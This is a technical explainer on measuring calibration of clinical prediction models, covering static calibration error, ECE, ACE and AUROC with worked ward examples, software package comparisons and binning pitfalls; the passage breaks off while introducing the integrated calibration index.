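# Static Calibration Error and AUROC in the Evaluation of Clinical Prediction Models

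## Predicted probabilities, calibration and ranking

A clinical prediction model estimates the probability that a patient has a disease, or will later develop one, from data such as age, laboratory values or an electrocardiogram. Some models are logistic regressions with a few predictors, and others are deep neural networks. Evaluators compute static calibration error (SCE) and AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, by comparing a model's predictions with patients' actual outcomes. SCE measures how far the predicted probabilities are from the observed frequencies, and AUROC measures how well the model ranks patients by risk.

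A model that predicts death within 30 days of admission outputs one probability for each patient. If the probability of death is 0.12, the probability of survival is 0.88. A model with several outcomes outputs a probability for each, and these must sum to 1. For a patient's state one week after admission, they might be 0.70 for discharged, 0.22 for still in hospital and 0.08 for died. Models of hospital data often need several outcomes, because a patient who dies or goes home can no longer have the event that the clinician wants to predict. *A comparison of regression models for static and dynamic prediction* (2024), which concerns bloodstream infections from central lines, notes that multinomial regression (logistic regression for more than two outcomes) can treat such competing events as separate categories.

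Calibration is the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 12%, for example, about 12 in 100 should have the outcome. Discrimination is how well the model ranks patients who have the outcome above those who do not. AUROC measures this as the probability that a random patient with the outcome gets a higher score than a random patient without it, with ties counted as one half. Dividing every predicted risk by 100 would make the probabilities far too low without changing the ranking. If every patient were instead given the average risk, the probabilities would match the observed frequency, but the model would no longer rank patients at all.

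*Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies the division by 100 to ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. After the division, even a woman at extremely high risk would fall below any sensible threshold for advanced surgery, but the AUROC would not change. Patients also use predicted probabilities directly. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of couples considering in vitro fertilisation. A model that badly overestimates their chance of a live birth gives them false hope, however well it ranks them. The paper also cites systematic reviews which found that studies assess calibration far less often than discrimination.

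### How medical statisticians measure calibration

The 2024 guidance by Van Calster and colleagues evaluated the ADNEX model on 894 women from outside the development data, 434 of whom had a malignant tumour. The model's AUROC was 0.91.

The O:E ratio is the observed number of events divided by the expected number, which is the sum of the model's predicted probabilities. For ADNEX, the ratio was 1.23. The predicted probabilities added up to about 353, but 434 malignancies occurred, so the model underestimated risk on average despite its good ranking.

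A calibration curve, also called a reliability diagram, plots observed frequency against predicted probability. A perfectly calibrated model's curve lies on the diagonal. Each patient either has the event or does not, so evaluators estimate the observed frequency by grouping patients with similar predictions (often into ten groups of equal size) or by fitting a smooth curve through the individual outcomes. The ADNEX curve ran above the diagonal almost everywhere, so the underestimation affected patients at nearly every level of predicted risk.

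The calibration slope measures the spread of the predictions. To obtain it, the evaluator fits a logistic regression of the outcome *Y* on the log-odds of the predicted probability *p*:

$$\operatorname{logit} P(Y=1) = a + b \cdot \operatorname{logit}(p)$$

The coefficient *b* is the slope, which is ideally 1. If *b* is 0.5 and *a* is 0, patients with a predicted risk of 90% have the event 75% of the time and patients with a predicted risk of 10% have it 25% of the time, so the predictions are too extreme in both directions. The usual cause is overfitting, where a model has learned noise in its development data. ADNEX had a slope of 0.93, so the spread of its predicted risks was about right, although the risks were too low overall. A model for obstructive coronary artery disease that Van Calster and colleagues described in 2019 had a slope of only 0.63 among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck. The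 calibration intercept is the value of *a* estimated with *b* fixed at 1. Like the O:E ratio, it measures whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, and its ideal value is 0.

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, coded 1 for an event and 0 for none. Lower is better. The score depends on how common the event is. A model that assigns every patient the event rate scores 0.25 when half the patients have the event and 0.09 when one in ten does. Both calibration and discrimination affect the score, so it does not measure calibration alone. *A hierarchical machine learning model for predicting self-harm and suicidal behaviour* compared a hierarchical model with a logistic regression in hospitalised patients with schizophrenia. The hierarchical model had a better Brier score (0.141 against 0.191) but a worse expected calibration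 error, the binned measure defined below (0.118 against 0.099), and a calibration slope much further from 1 (2.69 against 0.65). The confidence intervals overlap on both the Brier score and the calibration error, so their disagreement may be due to chance.

### Four levels of calibration

A model can pass one of these checks and fail another. In 2016, Van Calster, Nieboer and colleagues sorted calibration into four increasingly strict levels in *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined*. The 2019 and 2024 papers use the same levels.

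Mean calibration requires only that the average predicted risk equal the event rate (an O:E ratio of 1), so a model that assigns everybody the same risk can meet this requirement.

Weak calibration also requires the predictions to have the right spread, so the calibration intercept must be 0 and the slope 1. These conditions are still easy to meet, because a logistic regression fitted by maximum likelihood meets them automatically on its own development data, even when the form of the model is wrong. Van Calster and colleagues simulated 10,000 patients whose risk depended on a skewed biomarker, then fitted a model that left out the logarithmic transformation the biomarker needed. The intercept and slope were perfect, but the smooth calibration curve still departed from the diagonal.

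Most people who say "calibration" mean moderate calibration. In a moderately calibrated model, one in four patients with a predicted risk of 25% has the event, and the same correspondence holds at every other predicted risk. Calibration curves test for this level of calibration, and the 2016 paper suggests using at least 200 patients with the event and 200 without to get a reliable smooth curve. It also contains a proof that the net benefit of a moderately calibrated model (true positives minus weighted false positives, per patient) cannot be lower than that of treating everyone or treating no one.

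Strong calibration requires the predicted risk to be correct for every combination of predictor values. In one simulation, a model gave too much weight to two predictors and too little to two others, but the errors balanced out among patients with the same predicted risk, so the model had perfect moderate calibration without strong calibration. Strong calibration is nearly impossible to check in practice because there are too many combinations. Four predictors with three values each make 81, and in a validation set of 100 simulated patients, many combinations had only one patient, so the observed frequency could only be 0 or 1. Predicted and observed risks agreed almost perfectly only when the researchers used 10 million patients for development and another 10 million for validation. They call strong calibration utopian and advise modellers to aim for moderate calibration.

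### Expected calibration error

Researchers who compare many models want one number instead of many curves. In 2015 Naeini, Cooper and Hauskrecht, in *Obtaining Well Calibrated Probabilities Using Bayesian Binning*, defined the expected calibration error (ECE) for a binary outcome. The evaluator sorts the predictions into bins, which are intervals of predicted probability, and computes two averages in each bin *b*: the mean predicted probability $e_b$ and the observed fraction of events $o_b$. ECE is the average absolute gap between them, with each bin weighted by its share of the cases:

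$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\lvert o_b - e_b \rvert$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of cases in bin *b*, *N* the total number of cases and *B* the number of bins. The original experiments used ten bins. Suppose 600 patients fall in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.05 and an observed frequency of 0.08, and the other 400 fall in a bin with a mean prediction of 0.30 and an observed frequency of 0.25. The ECE is then 0.6 × 0.03 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.038.

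Naeini and colleagues reported both AUROC and ECE, and one of their simulated examples shows that a model can rank cases well but be poorly calibrated. A support vector machine, a classifier whose raw scores are not probabilities, had an AUROC of 1.00 (to two decimals) and an ECE of 0.14 on the test cases. After they remapped its scores with a fitted rising step function, the ECE fell to 0.00 and the AUROC stayed at 1.00.

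Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, applied the formula to problems with many classes. For each case they used only the probability of the class that the model rated most likely, which they call the confidence. They replaced the observed fraction of events with the accuracy, the fraction of cases in which that class was correct. The confidence of large modern image classifiers far exceeded their accuracy, whereas a small older network was close to calibrated. The paper prompted much further work on calibration. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, counts 82 major metrics and estimates that about ten new ones have appeared every year since.

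"ECE" can therefore refer to two different calculations, which can disagree even when there are only two outcomes. Suppose 100 patients have a predicted risk of death of 0.1 and 20 of them die, while another 100 have a predicted risk of 0.9 and all of them die. The ECE is 0.10 when calculated from the event probability, because both groups are off by 0.10. It is zero when calculated from the most likely class, because all 200 predictions have a confidence of 0.9 (in survival for the first group and death for the second) and 180 of them, or 90%, are correct. Binary clinical studies usually use the event probability. *Domain-generalizable oral cancer classification* does so with 15 bins containing equal numbers of images, and also reports the calibration slope and intercept because ECE depends on the choice of bins.

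With more than two outcomes, the usual ECE measures calibration only for the class predicted as most likely. Suppose a model gives each of 100 patients a 0.70 probability of being discharged, 0.20 of still being in hospital and 0.10 of dying. A week later, 70 have been discharged, 10 are still in hospital and 20 have died. The ECE is zero because the predicted probability of discharge matches its frequency, even though twice as many patients died as the model predicted.

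### Why SCE covers every class

*Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (Nixon, Dusenberry et al., 2019) proposed static calibration error (SCE) to address this gap. In its motivating example, a physician may care a great deal about the second or third most likely disease, because an improbable but dangerous condition can determine which test to order. SCE applies the binned comparison to each class separately, treating that class as the event and all others as the non-event, then averages over the classes.

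They also showed that the omission grows with the difficulty of the task. They repeatedly retrained a simple classifier of handwritten digits, assigning more of the labels at random each time. As the labels became noisier, the models became less confident, the right answer was more often their second or third choice, and the ECE left out a growing share of the sizeable probabilities. Much of clinical prediction resembles the noisier versions of this task, because the available data seldom determine what will happen to a patient.

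In the same year, Kull, Kängsepp and colleagues (2019) defined the same quantity in *Beyond temperature scaling* under the name class-wise ECE. Hebbalaguppe, Prakash and colleagues (2022) state in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine* that SCE and class-wise ECE are identical. Both names remain in use; *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* (2026), for instance, uses SCE with the original definition.

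Kull and colleagues also describe a real image classifier that passed a test of one kind of calibration and failed a test of the other. They corrected its probabilities for ten classes with a single fitted number. A statistical test at the 1% level then did not reject calibration for the probability of the most likely class (p = 0.017). The same kind of test did reject calibration for the ten classes taken separately (p < 0.0001), and for one class the predictions erred in the same direction in every bin.

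Class-wise calibration amounts to moderate calibration for each outcome separately. It is weaker than calibration of the whole set of probabilities, which requires that among all patients with the prediction 0.70, 0.22 and 0.08, the three outcomes occur in exactly those proportions. Nixon and colleagues write that with unlimited data and bins SCE is zero if and only if the model is calibrated, but this is true only if "calibrated" means class-wise calibrated. Lane lists "strong calibration" as one of the names for calibration of the whole set, whereas in the medical hierarchy the term means calibration for every combination of predictor values.

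### Two confusions of name

In "static calibration error" (SCE), Nixon and colleagues use "static" to mean that the bins have fixed boundaries, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Adaptive bins have boundaries that shift so that each bin holds the same number of predictions. Clinical researchers use "static" in an unrelated sense, for a model that predicts once, and call a model "dynamic" if it updates its prediction as the patient's condition changes, as in the title of the study of central-line infections. An evaluator can compute SCE for either kind of model.

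The abbreviation SCE is also ambiguous. *Comparing Calibration Error Metrics*, a University of Washington course note, uses it for squared calibration error, which averages the squared gaps for a binary outcome. If every prediction is off by 0.10, the squared calibration error is 0.01, but the static calibration error is 0.10, provided the bins are fine enough that the gaps do not cancel. A published SCE of 0.01 could therefore mean that the probabilities are off by one percentage point or by ten, depending on the formula.

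## How to compute static calibration error

The SCE formula of Nixon and colleagues averages an error $E_k$ over the classes:

$$\mathrm{SCE} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} E_k, \qquad E_k = \sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_{bk}}{N}\,\lvert \mathrm{acc}(b,k)-\mathrm{conf}(b,k)\rvert$$

Here *K* is the number of classes (the possible outcomes), *B* is the number of bins, *N* is the number of patients, and $n_{bk}$ is the number of patients whose predicted probability of class *k* falls in bin *b*. The mean of those predicted probabilities is conf(*b*,*k*), short for confidence. The fraction of the same patients whose outcome was class *k* is acc(*b*,*k*), short for accuracy.

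"Accuracy" is a confusing name for this last quantity. In the ECE of the most likely class, it meant how often the model's first choice was right, but here it means an observed frequency. If 100 patients have a predicted death risk of about 4% and 4 of them die, acc is only 0.04 even though the model is well calibrated for this group.

The procedure is as follows.

1. For every patient in a dataset that the model was not trained on, collect the *K* predicted probabilities and the outcome that occurred. Check that each patient's probabilities sum to 1.
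2. Fix the bins, for example ten intervals of width 0.1, and decide which bin a prediction on a boundary belongs to.
3. Take one class. Code the outcome as 1 for patients who had it and 0 for everyone else.
4. Sort all *N* patients into the bins by their predicted probability of that class.
5. In each bin that contains patients, compute the mean predicted probability and the observed frequency, and take the absolute difference.
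6. Multiply each difference by the bin's share of the patients and add up the products. The sum is the class error $E_k$.
7. Repeat steps 3 to 6 for the other classes, then average the class errors.

Empty bins contribute nothing to the sum, but they have no mean or frequency, so code that does not skip them may return a missing value.

### A worked example

Suppose a model predicts whether each of 100 ward patients will be discharged, still in hospital or dead after a week. The model makes only three different predictions, to keep the arithmetic short. It gives the 50 patients in group A probabilities of 0.74, 0.22 and 0.04 for the three outcomes, and 40 go home, 8 stay and 2 die. It gives the 30 patients in group B probabilities of 0.36, 0.46 and 0.18, and 12 go home, 15 stay and 3 die. It gives the 20 patients in group C probabilities of 0.06, 0.32 and 0.62, and 2 go home, 10 stay and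 8 die. With ten equal-width bins, no two groups share a bin for any outcome, so each row below is one bin.

| Outcome | Group | Bin | Predicted | Observed | Gap | Gap × share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharged | A | 0.7–0.8 | 0.74 | 40/50 = 0.80 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Discharged | B | 0.3–0.4 | 0.36 | 12/30 = 0.40 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Discharged | C | 0.0–0.1 | 0.06 | 2/20 = 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.008 |
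| Still in hospital | A | 0.2–0.3 | 0.22 | 8/50 = 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.030 |
| Still in hospital | B | 0.4–0.5 | 0.46 | 15/30 = 0.50 | 0.04 | 0.012 |
| Still in hospital | C | 0.3–0.4 | 0.32 | 10/20 = 0.50 | 0.18 | 0.036 |
| Died | A | 0.0–0.1 | 0.04 | 2/50 = 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.000 |
| Died | B | 0.1–0.2 | 0.18 | 3/30 = 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.024 |
| Died | C | 0.6–0.7 | 0.62 | 8/20 = 0.40 | 0.22 | 0.044 |

The class errors are 0.050 for discharge, 0.078 for remaining in hospital and 0.068 for death. The SCE is their average, 0.196 / 3, or about 0.065. The model's probabilities are off by about 6.5 percentage points on average.

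The ECE of the most likely class uses only three of the nine rows: discharge for group A, remaining in hospital for group B and death for group C. It comes to 0.030 + 0.012 + 0.044 = 0.086. SCE is the average gap over all 300 probabilities the model outputs, three per patient, while ECE is the average gap over the 100 that were the highest for their patient. The other 200 have an average gap of 0.055, so SCE is lower than ECE.

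SCE can also be larger than ECE. In the earlier example, the model predicted half the true risk of death but the correct probability of discharge. Its ECE is zero, but its SCE is (0 + 0.10 + 0.10) / 3, or about 0.067.

SCE omits some of the detail in the table. Group C's predicted risk of death was far too high and its predicted probability of a long stay was far too low, and a clinician planning beds would want to know both. Taking absolute values removes the direction of each error, and the average over classes doesn't show which outcome was affected, so an evaluator should also keep the class errors and the signed gaps. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues report the error of a single class separately as class-*j*-ECE.

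### Models with two outcomes

With two classes, SCE equals the ECE of the event probability, because SCE averages the errors of the two classes and these are equal. For example, a patient with a predicted risk of death of 0.18 has a predicted probability of survival of 0.82. If 10% of such patients die, 90% survive, and the gap between the predicted and observed rates is 0.08 for either outcome.

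The ward data show this if discharge and remaining in hospital are combined into "alive". The class error for death is still 0.068. For survival, the predictions are 0.96, 0.82 and 0.38 and the observed frequencies are 0.96, 0.90 and 0.60, so the class error is also 0.068. SCE is therefore 0.068.

The equality can fail slightly when predictions lie on a bin boundary. If each bin includes its lower limit, a risk of 0.30 is grouped with 0.35, but its complement, 0.70, is grouped with 0.75, the complement of 0.25. Such cases are rare when models output continuous probabilities but common when scores are rounded to the nearest 10%.

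### Which patients to count in a bin

The most likely coding mistake is miscounting $n_{bk}$, which is the number of patients whose predicted probability of class *k* falls in the bin, regardless of their actual outcome. Several papers describe it ambiguously or wrongly. Koller, Kauermann and Zhu (2022), in *Going Beyond One-Hot Encoding in Classification*, define it as the number of samples "belonging to class k" within the bin, and add that SCE weights its terms by class frequency. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues describe it as the number of samples "of" a class in a bin, which could mean either count.

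The literal reading, that the bin holds only cases that truly belong to class *k*, can't be right. Their formula for accuracy divides the number of such cases in the bin by the size of the bin, so the accuracy would always be 1.

On the ward data, the mistake can push the result in either direction. If a programmer computes the gaps correctly but weights them by the number of patients who had the outcome, the weights for death are 2, 3 and 8 out of 100 instead of 50, 30 and 20. SCE falls from 0.065 to 0.026, which makes the model look much better calibrated than it is. If the programmer instead removes all patients without the outcome before binning, every observed frequency becomes 1 and SCE rises to 0.162.

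Checking that the bin counts for each class add up to *N* catches both versions of the mistake. In the ward example, the counts should total 100 each for discharge, remaining in hospital and death. A program with the mistake would instead give 54, 33 and 13, the numbers of patients who had each outcome.

### Choosing the bins

There is no agreed number of bins. *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* uses 15, citing prior work, and Koller and colleagues use 20 for their main results. Nixon and colleagues describe the choice as a trade-off between bias and variance. Narrower bins follow the calibration curve more closely, which reduces bias, but each holds fewer patients, so its observed frequency varies more by chance. With 300 patients in 20 bins, the average bin holds 15, and one extra death raises its observed frequency by almost seven percentage points.

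Wide bins give steadier frequencies but combine patients whose risks differ. With five bins instead of ten, the SCE of the ward model drops to 0.045, because groups A and C now share a bin for the outcome "remaining in hospital" and their opposite errors nearly cancel. A single bin also gives 0.045, but SCE then compares only the average prediction for each outcome with its overall frequency. This is mean calibration, the weakest of the four levels. Binning makes SCE non-differentiable, so a training algorithm cannot minimise it directly. Hebbalaguppe and colleagues use the one-bin quantity, computed on small batches of cases, as a penalty during training.

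The number of bins may matter little when there is plenty of data. Koller and colleagues classified satellite images into ten types of urban area and calculated SCE with 10, 15, 20 and 25 bins. For their standard model, SCE was 1.01%, 1.01%, 1.03% and 1.03%. But they had thousands of test images, and many clinical validation sets have only a few hundred patients. Computing SCE with several different numbers of bins takes minutes and shows whether the result depends on the number used.

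**Equal-width or equal-count bins.** SCE uses bins of equal width, which have the same boundaries for every model and hospital. These bins work poorly when most predictions are close together. In a ward where few patients die, nearly all the predicted risks of death may be below 10% and fall into one bin. SCE then cannot show whether a model correctly separates 1% risks from 8% risks.

Nixon and colleagues therefore also proposed adaptive calibration error (ACE). The evaluator sorts the predictions for each class and cuts the list into *R* ranges with the same number of patients in each:

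$$\mathrm{ACE} = \frac{1}{KR}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\sum_{r=1}^{R}\lvert \mathrm{acc}(r,k)-\mathrm{conf}(r,k)\rvert$$

Each range holds 1/*R* of the patients, so the ACE formula is the SCE formula with 1/*R* in place of $n_{bk}/N$. With two ranges of 50 patients, the ward model's ACE is 0.065, the same as its SCE, because its predictions err in the same direction for groups that share a range.

Papers sometimes miscopy these formulas. *Calibration of Deep Learning Classification Models in fNIRS* (Cao and Luo, 2024), a study of classifiers for brain signals, gives the SCE formula correctly but prints ACE with an extra factor of $n_{bk}/N$. This divides by the number of ranges twice, so with ten ranges the printed formula gives a tenth of the correct value.

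The main evidence for equal-count bins comes from an experiment by Nixon and colleagues on an image classifier with ten classes. They ranked several recalibration methods by each calibration measure, using 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 bins, and checked whether the rankings agreed. The mean rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was 0.59 for measures with equal-count bins and 0.37 for those with equal-width bins. The difference is substantial, but it comes from one network and one set of photographs.

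The same paper acknowledges that equal-count bins become very wide where predictions are sparse. If only a few patients are at high risk, the top bin might extend from 0.15 to 0.90, even though the model may matter most for those high-risk patients. Tied predictions are also a problem, because cutting the ward patients into five bins of 20 would split the 50 identical predictions of group A, and the observed frequencies would then depend on the order in which the patients were listed.

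When most of a model's predictions are small, equal-count bins are usually better, along with a separate check of the highest-risk patients. Comparing results with published SCE values requires equal-width bins. Evaluators should report a result from equal-count bins as ACE, not SCE.

**Separate or pooled classes.** An evaluator could also put all 300 ward probabilities into one set of bins, regardless of outcome. For these data, pooling happens to give the same result, 0.065. In general, though, it lets an overestimated risk of death offset an underestimated chance of discharge when the two probabilities are similar. SCE prevents this by binning each class separately. In the same ranking experiment, measures that kept the classes separate were also less sensitive to the number of bins (0.55 against 0.41).

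### Thresholds, squared gaps and class weights

**Dropping tiny probabilities.** A classifier with 1,000 classes gives almost all of them a probability near zero. These predictions fill the lowest bins and lower the average error, because they are nearly always close to the observed frequency. Nixon and colleagues suggest leaving out predictions below a threshold such as 0.01 or 0.001. They call ACE with this threshold TACE.

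A clinical model with three outcomes does not have this problem, and a threshold could remove the predictions that SCE was designed to include. The effect also depends on how the software averages the remaining gaps. If the ward evaluation ignores probabilities below 0.05, it loses only group A's predicted risk of death, which was exactly right. If the software still divides the remaining gaps by all 100 patients, SCE stays at 0.065. If it divides them by the 50 patients left for that outcome, the class error for death doubles to 0.136 and SCE rises to 0.088.

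**Absolute or squared gaps.** Averaging the absolute gaps gives a result in units of probability, which is easy to explain. Squaring the gaps before averaging gives large errors more influence, and the evaluator usually takes the square root at the end to return to the original units. For the ward model, taking the root within each class gives 0.051 for discharge, 0.094 for remaining in hospital and 0.108 for death, with an average of 0.084. Death now has the largest error because of the gap of 0.22 in group C, whereas remaining in hospital had the largest with absolute gaps.

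Nixon and colleagues recommend squared gaps, but their evidence is mixed. They compared how different calibration measures ranked the same ten models. Measures with squared gaps agreed with each other more than measures with absolute gaps did on two image datasets (0.60 against 0.43, and 0.27 against 0.20), but less on the third (0.19 against 0.35). They were also more sensitive to the number of bins. Absolute gaps remain a reasonable default for a clinical report, and squared gaps make sense when one large error would do more harm than several small ones. Readers need to know which was used, because the same predictions give 0.065 with absolute gaps and 0.084 with squared gaps.

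SCE gives each outcome the same weight, however rare it is. Weighting each outcome by how often it occurred (54%, 33% and 13% on the ward) gives 0.062. Weighting by frequency better describes the probabilities of common outcomes, but an outcome that affects 1% of patients would have almost no effect on the result. Equal weights are more suitable when clinicians are most concerned about a rare outcome.

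Even with equal weights, rare outcomes have small class errors because their probabilities are small. If the model predicts a risk of 0.001 and the true frequency is 0.010, the gap is 0.009. A prediction of 0.300 for a true frequency of 0.309 has the same gap, although the first prediction is too low by a factor of ten. Nixon and colleagues mention that giving more weight to predictions near 0 and 1 would be ideal for rare events, but SCE does not do this.

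Dividing by *K* also limits how large SCE can be. For one patient, the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for what happened, 0 for everything else) add up to at most 2, reached when the model is certain of the wrong outcome. Averaging within bins cannot increase this total, so SCE cannot exceed 2/*K*, which is 0.67 for three classes and 0.02 for a hundred. This helps explain why a 100-class image classifier in *Enhancing Deep Neural Network Reliability with Refinement and Calibration* had an ECE of 5.95% but an SCE of only 0.22%. An SCE of 0.02 would be good for the ward model but the worst possible for a model with 100 diagnoses, so comparing SCE between models is fair only when they predict the same set of outcomes.

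### What current software computes

Software packages use the name "calibration error" for different quantities. PyHealth, a Python library for health data, has separate functions for the two main ones. `ece_classwise` computes SCE, and `ece_confidence_multiclass` computes the ECE of the most likely class. Both use 20 equal-width bins by default but can use equal-count bins instead.

The PyHealth code has two features that users might not expect. First, when the user sets a threshold, the function divides by the number of predictions that remain, as in the calculation that gave 0.088 above, and skips any class with no predictions left. The documentation suggests a threshold such as 1 divided by the number of classes, which is 0.001 for 1,000 classes but 0.33 for three. On the ward, a threshold of 0.33 would discard 170 of the 300 probabilities. The default threshold of zero avoids this problem.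 Second, with equal-count bins, the code divides the sorted list by position, so patients with identical predictions can end up in different bins.

TorchMetrics, a widely used Python library of evaluation measures, has no class-wise option and computes calibration error only for the most likely class when there are several possible outcomes. Its documentation page, *Calibration Error*, lists a default of 15 equal-width bins and a choice between absolute gaps, squared gaps and the largest gap. The documentation for a later version still describes a "top-label" error.

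The page uses the same label for the binary function, but its worked example shows that this function uses the event probability. The example has two bins and five predictions (0.25, 0.25, 0.55, 0.75 and 0.75), and the last three cases had the event. The page gives the largest gap as 0.3167. Binning the event probability produces this gap in the upper bin, where the mean prediction is 0.6833 and all three cases had the event. If the function used the probability of the most likely class instead, all five cases would fall in the upper bin and the gap would be 0.29.

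Users of TorchMetrics can therefore obtain SCE by applying the binary function to each class's column of probabilities and averaging the results. They should pass it probabilities rather than the model's raw scores, because the function converts raw scores one at a time, without making the classes sum to 1. The TorchUncertainty library automates this calculation and can return the class errors separately, summed or averaged.

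In R, the `ece()` function in the probcal package computes SCE by default. The package manual, *Calibration of Binary and Multiclass Probabilities* (Marinho, 2026), describes the class-wise form as "also known as the static calibration error". Setting `type = "confidence"` gives the most-likely-class version instead. The function uses ten equal-width bins by default and has options for equal-count bins and squared gaps. Another function, `ace()`, computes average, not adaptive, calibration error. It uses equal-width bins and weights all non-empty bins equally, so a bin with 2 patients counts as much as one with 200.

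The table shows the result of each function's documented formula for the ward data with default settings. The functions use different default numbers of bins, but this has no effect here because the model makes only three distinct predictions.

| Package | Function | Probabilities used | Default bins | Ward result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PyHealth | `ece_classwise` | every class | 20 | 0.065 |
| PyHealth | `ece_confidence_multiclass` | most likely class | 20 | 0.086 |
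| TorchMetrics | `MulticlassCalibrationError` | most likely class | 15 | 0.086 |
| TorchUncertainty | `ClasswiseCalibrationError` | every class | 15 | 0.065 |
| probcal | `ece()` | every class | 10 | 0.065 |
| probcal | `ace()` | every class, bins weighted equally | 10 | 0.080 |

Packages also treat bin boundaries differently. PyHealth puts a prediction of exactly 0.5 in the lower of two bins, while probcal puts it in the upper one. For a model with rounded outputs, this difference alone can make two correct programs compute different errors.

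Running an unfamiliar function on a small example can show what it computes. An example in the PyHealth documentation has three cases and two bins. The predicted probabilities are (0.2, 0.2, 0.6), (0.2, 0.31, 0.49) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8), and the true classes are the third, the second and the third. The class errors are 0.167, 0.130 and 0.363. A function that computes SCE should return their average, 0.22, and one that adds them without averaging should return 0.66. A function that computes the ECE of the most likely class should return 0.363.

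## Where static calibration error misleads

The ward model in the worked example had an SCE of 0.065, but the true average error of its probabilities could be larger or smaller. *Noisy-Label Calibration with Multiple Unreliable Labels* (2026) gives two reasons. Opposite errors within a bin can cancel out, which makes the SCE too low. Sampling also adds random error to each bin's average, which usually makes the SCE too high. In *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation*, Roelofs, Cain and colleagues (2020) simulated models whose true error they knew, and found that the binned error could be above or below it, depending on the number of cases and bins.

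### Opposite errors in the same bin

Nixon and colleagues constructed an extreme case with two classes and 1,000 predictions. The model gives its preferred class a probability of 0.52 in 450 cases and is wrong every time. In the other 550, it gives a probability of 0.58 and is right every time. With ten equal-width bins, all 1,000 predictions fall between 0.5 and 0.6. Their mean is 0.553 and the model is right in 55% of cases, so the calibration error is 0.003. SCE is also 0.003, because there are only two classes. But the actual gap between probability and accuracy is 0.52 in the first group and 0.42 in the second, a weighted average of 0.465. With 20 bins, the two groups fall into different bins and the result rises to 0.465.

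Static calibration error can miss errors that cancel within a bin. Suppose a model gives 500 patients a 2% risk of death and another 500 an 8% risk, and 25 patients die in each group. Both groups had a 5% risk, so every prediction was off by three percentage points. But in the bin from 0 to 0.1, the mean prediction and the observed frequency are both 5%, so the calibration error for the death class is zero. Complete cancellation is rare in real models, but partial cancellation is likely wherever many predictions share a bin.

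*A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (2026) describes the binned error as the exact error of a coarser model that replaces each prediction with the average prediction in its bin. This coarser model can be well calibrated even when the original is not. With unlimited data, the binned error can therefore understate the true error but never exceed it.

An evaluator can check whether opposite errors are cancelling out within bins by splitting each bin in two and recomputing SCE. Splitting bins never lowers SCE, and a large increase suggests cancellation. However, chance also raises SCE, because the smaller bins have noisier frequencies.

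Roelofs and colleagues describe a variant that compares each prediction, rather than the bin's average prediction, with the observed frequency in its bin. The variant doesn't solve the problem, because it still uses one observed frequency for the whole bin. It gives the correct error of 0.03 for the patients with predicted risks of 2% and 8%, but it would also give 0.03 if those were their true risks and the model were perfect. In Nixon and colleagues' example, it gives 0.03 instead of 0.465.

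### Results that change with the bins

Even when cancellation is mild, the choice of bins can change how models rank, as the earlier comparison of bin counts showed. In a broader comparison, Nixon and colleagues ranked eight recalibration methods with 32 calibration measures, one for each combination of five choices: equal-width or equal-count bins, all probabilities or only the highest, separate or pooled classes, a threshold or none, and absolute or squared gaps. Six methods ranked first under at least one measure. Temperature scaling, which adjusts all the probabilities with a single fitted number, ranked first by the ECE of the most likely class but fourth by SCE. A method that corrects each class in separate bins ranked sixth by ECE and first by SCE.

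Squaring the gaps in SCE sometimes changed the ranking of methods more than changing the type of bin did. Replacing SCE with ACE, its equal-count version, only swapped the methods in third and fourth place, whereas squaring the gaps moved the first-placed method to fifth. These results are from 2019, for one image classifier and one set of small photographs, and ranks do not show how close the methods were. They are a good reason to distrust a small difference in SCE between two models, but they cannot show how often clinical comparisons would change.

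Roelofs and colleagues later compared the measures with a known true error. They fitted smooth curves to the outputs of ten image classifiers, simulated new data from those curves, and calculated how far each measure was from the true error on average. Estimates from equal-count bins were consistently closer than those from equal-width bins. The classifiers were usually very confident, so equal-width binning put most cases in the top bin and only a few in the others. The best number of bins grew with the number of cases.

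They therefore proposed choosing the number of bins from the data. Their "sweep" method starts with two equal-count bins and adds more until a bin with higher predictions has a lower observed frequency than the one before it, on the assumption that such a reversal is due to chance. They then tested whether each measure would identify the best of three recalibration methods, as judged by the fitted curves. The usual measure, with 15 equal-width bins, identified the best method for three of the ten classifiers, and the sweep method did so for seven.

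Equal-count bins did less well in small samples. Posocco and Bonnefoy (2021), in *Estimating Expected Calibration Errors*, tested several measures on 30 to 500 simulated cases. For the most likely class, switching to equal-count bins without other changes made the estimates worse, probably by making them more variable. For the class-wise error, which SCE estimates, no method was best at every sample size. With fewer than 100 cases, the most accurate method used equal-count bins, shared each case between the two nearest bins, and set the number of bins to the square root of the number of cases. With more cases, a small fixed number of bins worked better.

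### Smooth curves and the indices based on them

Medical statisticians often avoid bins by fitting a smooth calibration curve. The integrated calibration index (ICI) is the average distance between the curve and the predictions:

$$\mathrm{ICI} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lvert \hat{c}(p_i)-p_i\rvert$$

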